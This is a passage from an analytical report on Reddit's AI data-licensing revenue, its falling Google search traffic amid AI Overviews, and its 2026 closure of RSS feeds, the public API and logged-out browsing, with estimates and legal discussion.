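This revenue line barely moved from the third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, which is consistent with fixed fees that Reddit generally spreads evenly over the life of a contract. It then rose by a third in nine months, although Reddit had announced no large new AI customer. Smaller customers may account for the increase. On the July 2026 earnings call, Reddit (2026) described growing interest in its data "for different use cases or at different scales", but gave no breakdown.

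Some of Reddit's other revenue is unrelated to AI. In Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Drew Vollero said only that other revenue "includes" data licensing. MarketBeat (2025) noted that Reddit also sells Premium memberships, which remove advertisements.

Reddit's accounts from before the large licences give a rough idea of how much to subtract. In 2023, about 2% of its $804 million in revenue came from sources other than advertising, or about $4 million a quarter. If memberships and other non-licensing sources still bring in that much, licensing earned about $44 million in the third quarter of 2026. Google's reported fee of $60 million a year would account for $15 million of that and OpenAI's reported $70 million for $17.5 million, leaving around $11 million from all other licensees. Neither fee is confirmed, so the $11 million estimate could easily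 be off by half.

### How AI answers compete with Reddit

Google now answers many searches itself. Its AI Overviews feature puts a summary written by a language model above the usual links, and its AI Mode is a version of search that works more like a chatbot. By October 2026, AI Overviews had about 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode about 1 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026).

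Suppose someone wants to know whether a ten-year-old dishwasher is worth repairing. A few years ago, Google might have sent them to a Reddit thread about it, where Reddit would have shown them advertisements. Now Google can summarise the thread, so they get an answer without opening Reddit. Under a fixed licence fee, Reddit earns nothing extra from that answer.

Reddit also loses the chance to turn that person into a regular user. Jen Wong, its chief operating officer, has said that logged-in users spend about five minutes a day on the site in their first year and forty by their fifth, according to a post by the search consultant Glenn Gabe quoted in *Reddit Continues To Decline* (Schwartz, 2026). Regular users also write the posts that Reddit licenses, so a fall in visits could eventually hurt both businesses.

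There is independent evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks. The Pew Research Center found that people who saw an AI summary on Google were significantly less likely to click on a link to another site, and clicked on links inside the summary only 1% of the time, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Pew observed ordinary searches rather than running an experiment, so part of the difference could be due to the kinds of questions that produce a summary. It did not measure visits to Reddit specifically.

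The magazine pointed out in another article that Google sometimes ranks Reddit threads above the news stories they discuss, so Reddit takes readers from the publishers who did the reporting. It also described brands filling threads with AI-generated posts in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Reddit's prominence in AI answers gives developers a reason to pay for its data, but it also attracts marketing posts that make the data worse.

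### What Reddit wants besides a fixed fee

Reddit negotiated its Google licence before Google introduced AI Overviews to the general public in May 2024. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Reddit was in early talks with Google about a new agreement. Reddit wanted Google's AI products to send it more users, ideally ones who would start posting. It was also interested in "dynamic pricing", under which it would earn more as its posts became more important to AI answers.

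That same month Reddit backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets websites publish machine-readable terms for AI companies. One option is payment per inference, a charge each time a model uses a site's content to answer someone.

If each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews saw four answers a month that draw on Reddit, that would be 120 billion answers a year, and a $60 million fee would come to a twentieth of a cent per answer. If the number of answers doubled, Reddit would still get $60 million under a fixed fee, or a fortieth of a cent per answer, but $120 million under usage pricing.

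But under usage pricing, Reddit would need a right to audit Google's count of the answers, because only Google can count them. The companies would also have to agree on what Reddit is owed when an answer draws on five websites, or when a model uses something it learned in training. Usage pricing would also give Google a reason to use Reddit less. A fixed fee protects Reddit from that risk, and this protection looks more valuable after 2026, when Reddit's position in Google's results got worse.

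In October 2025, Huffman said that AI search was "not a traffic driver today", but he called Reddit's relationships with its AI partners "healthy" and thought the companies could help improve each other's products, according to AdExchanger. Google's Gemini model already powers Reddit's own search tool, Reddit Answers.

In July 2026 he listed four uses of Reddit's data: initial training, later training that teaches models how to talk, "grounding" (retrieval) and search indexes. Reddit could presumably charge for each separately. He also said that Reddit wanted more than clicks from its partners because it aimed to bring people into its communities.

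### Reports of a break with Google

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit might stop letting Google use its content. Other outlets soon followed, including The Next Web with *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. Google replied that it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day and that AI Overviews spread traffic across a wider range of sites. Liz Reid, its head of search, said traditional links were not going away.

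Google's reply could be true even if Reddit's complaint is valid. Billions of clicks a day could still be fewer than before, and spreading them over more sites would probably leave fewer for a site that used to get an unusually large share.

On 30 July, an analyst asked Huffman whether he could imagine not licensing data to Google and OpenAI the following year. Huffman did not rule this out, saying that "the range of outcomes is wide" and that training, ordinary links and AI Overviews were "all independent decisions". When another analyst asked when the licensing talks would be resolved, he talked about search traffic instead. Bell (2026), in *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*, highlighted his remark that "people don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit."

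There is some evidence for this. Huffman said "Reddit" was the sixth most searched word on Google in the United States in 2024 (Fortune, 2024), so many people were using Google specifically to find Reddit threads. But if hardly anyone wanted a summary, AI Overviews would not be costing Reddit many visits.

Reddit may also find it harder than Huffman suggested to decide on each use separately. Google has long used the same crawler for its links and its AI Overviews, so a site that blocks the crawler to stay out of the summaries disappears from the links too. Google also said that its 2024 licence did not change how it used pages anyone could crawl, so ending the licence would not necessarily stop the summaries. Reddit would have to block Google's crawler as well, or get Google to agree to different terms.

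Reddit would risk much less by cutting off OpenAI than by cutting off Google, because ChatGPT sends it little traffic. It would still lose OpenAI's licence fee and perhaps OpenAI's help with its products.

#### The state of the contracts

Reddit had not announced a renewal with either company by early December 2026. It was to keep its existing agreements when it closed free routes to its data that autumn, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

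Reddit's January 2024 contracts run for two to three years, so the longest should expire around January 2027. On the July call, Citi analyst Ron Josey also referred to renewals early in the first quarter. If OpenAI's contract runs for three years, it will end in May 2027.

Investors had hoped for new deals sooner. Reddit's shares fell 21% after the July results, their worst drop ever at the time, and The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributed the fall to a lack of new licences. Rich Greenfield, an analyst at LightShed Partners, gave Huffman a different explanation on the call: investors thought Reddit had a problem with its user numbers, especially in the United States.

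Greenfield's explanation seems more important. Reddit had been buying back shares at an average of about $157, which valued the company at roughly $32 billion. A 21% fall from that price would be a loss of almost $7 billion, more than 100 times Google's reported annual fee. Some investors may have expected much larger licences, but worries about advertising can more easily explain a loss of that size.

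### The fall in search traffic

Reddit depended heavily on Google well before the decline. In October 2025, Huffman said that about half of its traffic came directly and half from Google, Search Engine Roundtable reported. Earlier that year, changes to Google's ranking system had made Reddit's forums less visible, according to The Desk (2025). By the third quarter of 2025, visits from search were roughly flat.

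Search referrals (visits that begin with a click on a search result) weakened again late in the second quarter of 2026 and fell "meaningfully" in the third. In October, they fell by more than one million a week on average, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). The decline was largest among logged-out visitors and on the website, but it also affected logged-in users and the app.

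Reddit averaged 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter, the same as in the second. Growth of 3% elsewhere offset a 5% fall in the United States. The US decline matters for advertising because about 80% of Reddit's revenue comes from the United States.

Reddit then warned that its daily users could fall by a "low-double-digit percentage" in the fourth quarter if the trend continued. A 12% fall would leave around 115 million, slightly fewer than the 116 million it averaged in the third quarter of 2025. If the October figure refers to daily visitors, it roughly fits the warning, because a million fewer each week would come to 13 million over a quarter, or 10% of the total.

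This was a conditional forecast, and Reddit will not report its fourth-quarter numbers until early 2027. Its shares fell 29% the next day, according to CNBC, as cited in Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Lowered Reddit's Traffic. Its Stock Dropped 29%* (2026). Reddit had also forecast lower sales than analysts expected, so Google may not have caused the whole fall.

Outside estimates suggest that the decline continued in November. Schwartz published charts from Semrush and Sistrix, two companies that track search rankings, in which Reddit appeared for fewer searches. Gabe found further drops in Germany, Italy and Spain after Google updated its ranking system that month. Semrush and Sistrix estimate how visible a site is in search results but do not count visits, so their charts are weaker evidence than Reddit's own figures.

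### Why the visits fell

Huffman mostly blames AI. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Reddit Stock Drops Over 33% After Declining Google Search Traffic* that Huffman told CNBC the third-quarter decline was due to the "shift to AI mode and AI overviews". On the October earnings call, he more cautiously called this his leading hypothesis.

A competing explanation is that Google demoted Reddit's machine-translated pages. Reddit had published tens of millions of them to attract readers outside English-speaking countries. Gabe found that these pages lost much of their visibility after Google changed its rankings in May 2026 and acted against spam in June. Huffman accepted that this contributed, mainly outside the United States, but Reddit has not said how many visits it lost to each cause.

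Translation is probably not the whole explanation, because daily users fell in the United States, where few people need a German version of an English thread, and rose abroad. However, marketing and product changes could have hidden a loss of search visitors in other countries.

The Semrush chart casts doubt on Huffman's account, because an AI summary can stop people from clicking on a Reddit link but does not by itself remove the link from the results. If Reddit does appear for far fewer searches, Google must have changed how it ranks the site, or at least its translated pages. Google says Reddit gets no special preference. It may simply be ranking Reddit threads lower after years in which they were unusually prominent.

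Reddit could settle much of this with the data Google gives every website owner on how often a page appeared in search results, its average position and how often people clicked. If the American pages kept their positions but people clicked less, AI answers would be the likely cause, whereas fewer appearances or lower positions would suggest ranking changes. Reddit has not published these numbers. It has some reason to emphasise AI while it negotiates, because it can argue more strongly for a higher fee if Google's use of Reddit's posts caused the lost visits.

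Both causes probably matter, with translation more important abroad and AI answers more important in the United States, but the public evidence does not justify putting a percentage on either.

### How large a loss would cancel Google's fee?

If Google pays $60 million a year in equal instalments, it pays Reddit $15 million a quarter. Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, and losing 1.8% of that would cancel out the fee. Advertising revenue grew by $85 million between the second and third quarters, so Reddit could lose as much as Google's quarterly fee and still report strong growth.

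Converting this into a number of visitors takes a few more assumptions, because people who arrive from Google bring in less revenue than regular users. Reddit says that logged-in and app users generate more than 80% of its revenue from users. If the other 20% of advertising revenue, $169 million a quarter, all comes from search visitors, and they make up half of Reddit's daily users, or 65 million people, each would bring in $2.60 a quarter.

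| Illustration | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of visitors that cancels the fee | $15 million ÷ $2.60 | 5.8 million daily users |
| Cost of a 12% fall in daily users | 15.6 million × $2.60 | $41 million a quarter |
| Cost of losing every search visitor | 65 million × $2.60 | $169 million a quarter |

On these assumptions, the fall that Reddit warned of would cost it almost three times what Google reportedly pays. If AI answers caused just 37% or so of that fall, the loss would cancel out Google's fee.

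The 20% share is a maximum, so the real cost is probably lower. If search visitors bring in only 10% of advertising revenue, Reddit would have to lose 11.5 million of them to offset the fee, still a fall of less than 12%. At 5%, it would have to lose 23 million. Reddit might also recover some of this by charging advertisers more for the remaining audience. But the calculation leaves out the search visitors who would have become regular users, and they may be the most valuable.

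Reddit would not necessarily gain by ending the licence. If Google kept summarising Reddit posts, Reddit would lose the fee and get no visits back. If Reddit blocked Google's crawler, it could lose every search visitor, at a cost of up to eleven times the fee, and Google could still write its dishwasher answer from other websites. The comparison helps explain why Huffman is asking for more than a slightly higher fee. An increase from $60 million to $90 million a year would cover a loss of less than 1% of advertising revenue.

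Reddit's threat to leave becomes more believable as its search traffic shrinks, because it has fewer visits left to lose. Google can afford to pay more. Its search advertising brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, or about Reddit's annual fee every two hours. But Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, told investors that AI Mode makes less money than traditional search, which gives Google a reason to resist paying websites for every answer.

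## Autumn 2026: Reddit closes public access

Reddit's lawsuits concern text that other companies allegedly took. In autumn 2026, Reddit also began closing the public routes that programs could use to collect more. On 30 September, it announced that it would end its RSS feeds and public access to its API. On 29 October, Huffman announced that Reddit would become a site people mostly use with an account.

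### The feeds and the public API

RSS is a web format that lets a program check a page for new items. Someone who likes r/gardening can follow it in a feed reader, alongside news sites and blogs, without opening Reddit. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* that the feeds need no login, which makes them convenient for readers and easy to scrape. They list only recent items, so they are probably more useful for retrieval than for training on years of old posts.

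Reddit told moderators that RSS had become "a common surface for large-scale scraping and automated abuse", according to *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026). Reddit published no figures. The software developer Jeff Johnson, whom Tsai quotes, doubted the explanation. He noted in June that Reddit had already limited how often programs could fetch its feeds, and asked why it didn't tighten those limits.

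Tighter limits on requests might not have worked well, because a scraper can spread its requests over thousands of IP addresses, while an honest feed service may fetch posts for thousands of readers from only a few addresses. But Reddit could have given each account holder a private feed URL and cut off any that scrapers abused. That would have been more work for Reddit but much less disruptive for readers.

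The API closure affects access that remained free after the 2023 price rise, including for moderation bots and research tools. Developers have to move their apps to Devvit, Reddit's Developer Platform, or have a written agreement with the company. The dates below come from Reddit's posts to moderators and developers, as Rijo reported them.

| Date | Scheduled change |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access |
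| 13 November 2026 | Reddit stops supporting RSS feeds |
| 30 November 2026 | Registration closes for payments to developers who move their apps |
| 12 January 2027 | Reddit starts cutting off apps and bots whose developers have not registered or responded to it |
| March 2027 (no day given) | Public API access ends for all remaining apps and users |

This timetable was firmer than developers had reason to expect. In August, Reddit announced that third-party apps would have to move to its platform, as The Next Web (2026) reported, but it also said it would "continue to support limited public API access". An administrator told developers, "It honestly won't happen this year." Eight weeks later, Reddit set an end date for that access, though it technically kept the administrator's promise because no existing app loses access before 2027.

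*Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers had registered more than 14,000 apps and bots for the move by the end of September. Reddit offered $1,000 for each eligible app that completes the move, from a $1 million fund that would cover about 7% of those registered.

#### Who keeps access

Partners with written agreements are exempt from the API closure, so Google and OpenAI keep their feeds for as long as their contracts last. Some smaller companies may keep theirs too. John Brayton, who makes the feed reader Unread, wrote that the rival service Feedly gets Reddit posts through the API and expects to continue.

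Hutchinson (2026) concluded in *Reddit ends support for RSS feeds* that all access to Reddit's data would now cost money. That is probably about right for a company that wants to copy posts to its own computers, but it seems too strong for apps on the Developer Platform, since Reddit is paying some developers to move there.

The timing also helps Reddit commercially. The longest licences it signed in January 2024 should expire around January 2027, two months before the public API closes. An AI company deciding whether to renew will have fewer free alternatives, at least for new posts.

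### The plan to make login normal

Huffman announced the login plan on his Reddit profile, hours before the company's quarterly earnings call. He wrote that Reddit had "allowed logged-out access to basically all of Reddit for the last two decades" (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*). Most of Reddit's daily users were logged out in the second quarter of 2026 (77.7 million of 130.3 million). *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026) puts the third-quarter number at 76.8 million, or 59% of the same total.

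Reddit says that its homepage will stay open and that people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the post they came for without logging in. When users objected to the change, Huffman replied that such one-off visitors "aren't the primary target here". The change therefore seems aimed at people who browse Reddit regularly without an account. Reddit has not decided how much else someone arriving from a search engine may read, such as a second thread or the rest of the subreddit.

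*Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the first tests were to begin in the fourth quarter of 2026 in selected markets outside the United States, followed by a gradual rollout. Huffman did not name the markets. Reddit will measure success partly by the share of visitors who log in. Tests that start so late in the year are unlikely to produce many results before Reddit reports its fourth-quarter figures in early 2027.

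In May 2026 Reddit had tested a harsher measure, a prompt that stopped some logged-out iPhone users from browsing further unless they downloaded the app, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit tests aggressive mobile prompt pushing iPhone users into its app* (2026). The company said the test covered only a small number of frequent visitors.

#### Huffman's reasons

Huffman gave four reasons for the plan: a better experience for users, more advertising revenue, safety regulation and the protection of Reddit's data. On user experience, he argued that Reddit has become too big to show everyone the same thing, and that accounts let it recommend communities people will like. He said less about regulation, but several countries now require age checks for some users or content, and these checks are easier to apply to accounts than to anonymous visitors.

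The advertising argument is plausible. Reddit attributes 80% of its user revenue to logged-in users and app users. If the 53.5 million logged-in users bring in that 80% and the 76.8 million logged-out users bring in the other 20%, a logged-in user is worth nearly six times as much as a logged-out one. Reddit would then break even if about one in six people shown a login screen signed up and the others left for good.

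New members are unlikely to be worth that much at first, though, because people use Reddit more the longer they have had an account. If a new member is worth only twice as much as a logged-out visitor, half of the visitors who see the screen would have to sign up for Reddit to break even.

Huffman wrote that "the vast majority" of unauthorised access to Reddit's data happens through logged-out pages. The claim is plausible, since scrapers have little reason to create accounts while they can read nearly everything without them. He did not give a figure or explain how Reddit had measured it. He also said that Reddit would keep licensing its data, because contracts let it control what buyers do with posts and how they present them.

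Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, believed only two of the three reasons Huffman gave Axios. Heer argued that Reddit was restricting access because it was "not making enough money for shareholders", and noted that the company would not pay users for their contributions. However, preventing scraping and earning more from advertising are hard to separate as motives, because the same login screen makes visitors more valuable to advertisers and Reddit's text harder to get without a licence.

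### What a login would change for scrapers

Reddit now has to recognise scrapers mainly by their internet addresses and behaviour. If it required a login, each request would also carry an account name, so Reddit could limit how many pages an account loads and ban those that load too many. Reddit held more than 27 billion posts and comments in the third quarter of 2026. At 100 to a page, they would fill 270 million pages, and copying them all in a month would take 9,000 accounts if each could load 1,000 pages a day.

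That would be a nuisance for a scraping firm but still feasible, because people sell fake and stolen accounts in bulk. Reddit could require a phone number from everyone who registers, but this would deter some people it hopes to sign up.

The exception for search visitors may be the larger weakness. A scraper can find a thread's URL through a search engine, then open the page as if it had clicked the result. The browser normally tells a site which page a visitor came from, but software can fake that. Reddit could require a login after two or three threads, but a scraper could get around that by changing its IP address. The plan also doesn't address firms that allegedly take snippets of Reddit posts from Google's results.

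No court has considered the login plan, so its legal effects can only be inferred from earlier cases. The clearest gain for Reddit would be in contract law, because anyone who registers expressly agrees to the User Agreement, and Reddit can record when. That would avoid much of the dispute over whether a bot accepts terms by loading a public page. Reddit would still have to find out who was behind an account, and an express agreement would not answer Anthropic's argument that a claim over a promise not to copy posts is really a copyright claim.

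A login is also a more conventional access barrier than a robots.txt file. A scraper that bypassed it would risk claims under section 1201 and perhaps under the federal anti-hacking law, since hiQ's success against LinkedIn depended on the pages being open to everyone. But a scraper that signs up and logs in normally may not have circumvented the login under section 1201. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York held that using a valid password without permission was not circumvention. Reddit would have a good contract claim against such a scraper, but its section 1201 claim would be doubtful.

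Requiring a login now does not show that Anthropic accepted Reddit's terms in 2021 or 2024, and it does not remove posts from archives or models that already contain them. Anthropic might even quote Huffman's statement that Reddit allowed logged-out access for two decades in its defense. Reddit would likely reply that it allowed people to read the site, not companies to copy it in bulk.

### What the closures cost other people

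Moderators had used RSS to learn about new posts in the forums they moderate. One wrote that it was "the only way I find out about posts in subs like this one". Reddit recommended Discord Relay, an app that sends alerts to the chat services Discord and Slack. Johnson thought it absurd to need a competing social network to use Reddit. For readers who are not moderators, "there is no replacement", Reddit wrote in the post that Constantin quoted.

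Volunteers wrote many moderation bots in the programming language Python, while apps on the Developer Platform use TypeScript, so moving a bot can mean rewriting it. A payment of $1,000 would cover only a few days of a professional programmer's time. However, Reddit gave developers more than five months' notice and will run the new apps on its own servers, so volunteers won't have to maintain any.

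Reddit is also restricting Old Reddit, the plainer design that many long-standing users prefer. It has required a login since July 2026, and within a few months only moderators and people who have used it in the past six months will keep access. Reddit says these groups include "the vast majority" of Old Reddit's users, so the immediate harm is small, but newcomers won't be able to choose it.

Small companies may find a written agreement hard to get. GummySearch, which analysed Reddit discussions for market research, could not agree terms with Reddit for a commercial licence. It stopped accepting new customers on 30 November 2025, ten months before Reddit announced the wider closure. Existing subscribers could use it until their subscriptions ran out, at most a year later.

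Johnson said he would close the subreddit where he supports customers of his own software.

Researchers face a similar choice between Reddit's platform and an agreement. The platform suits tools that work inside particular communities, but a linguist who wants to compare slang in 500 subreddits has to take data off the platform to analyse it. An agreement might allow that, but it would also let Reddit decide who may study it, which is awkward for someone investigating, say, whether the company enforces its own rules on harassment. Lofgren had a similar worry in 2024. Researchers without an agreement could fall back on old archives, which would become steadily more out of date.

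Reddit's policy that year had raised the possibility of free access for researchers and the Internet Archive. In August 2025, however, The Verge reported that Reddit would stop the Archive's Wayback Machine from saving any Reddit page except the homepage. Reddit said AI companies had scraped its posts from the Archive's copies. It also objected that the Archive kept posts after users had deleted them, and said the limits would last until the Archive could deal with both problems. The Archive said it was still discussing the matter with Reddit.

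Both of Reddit's objections are reasonable. A saved copy of the sleeping-pill post would keep it readable after its author chose to delete it, whether or not an AI company found it. But the limits also cover millions of harmless discussions. Someone studying the GameStop episode of 2021 can look for saved threads from r/wallstreetbets. For a similar episode in 2026, the Wayback Machine would have only Reddit's homepage, which shows the titles of some popular posts but no comments.
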